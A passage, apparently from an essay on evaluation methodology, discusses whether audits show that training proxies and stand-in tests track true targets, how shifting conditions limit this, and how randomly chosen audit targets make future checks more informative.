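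The source and its tasks may also have changed by the time the results arrive. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the claim that a training proxy tracks the true task from the claim that it will keep doing so once the system is in use. An audit supports the first claim for the period it covers, but it supports the second only if conditions stay similar.

Defenders can reply that old audits still help in judging the method of building stand-ins, even when the particular source is out of date. If a tester has used the same method ten times and recorded the gap between the stand-in score and the eventual target score each time, the chance that the next gap will be larger than all ten is 1 in 11. This assumes that whole tests, rather than single questions, are exchangeable and that no gaps tie. The ten recorded gaps would give the tester a measured allowance for error, but none of the eight cases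 has close to ten comparable audits.

A tester can make future audits more informative by choosing some targets at random in advance and paying to have them settled, rather than waiting for the easier ones to become checkable on their own. This can be expensive, as it was for Google's largest circuit, and the audit still excludes any target that no amount of money can settle.
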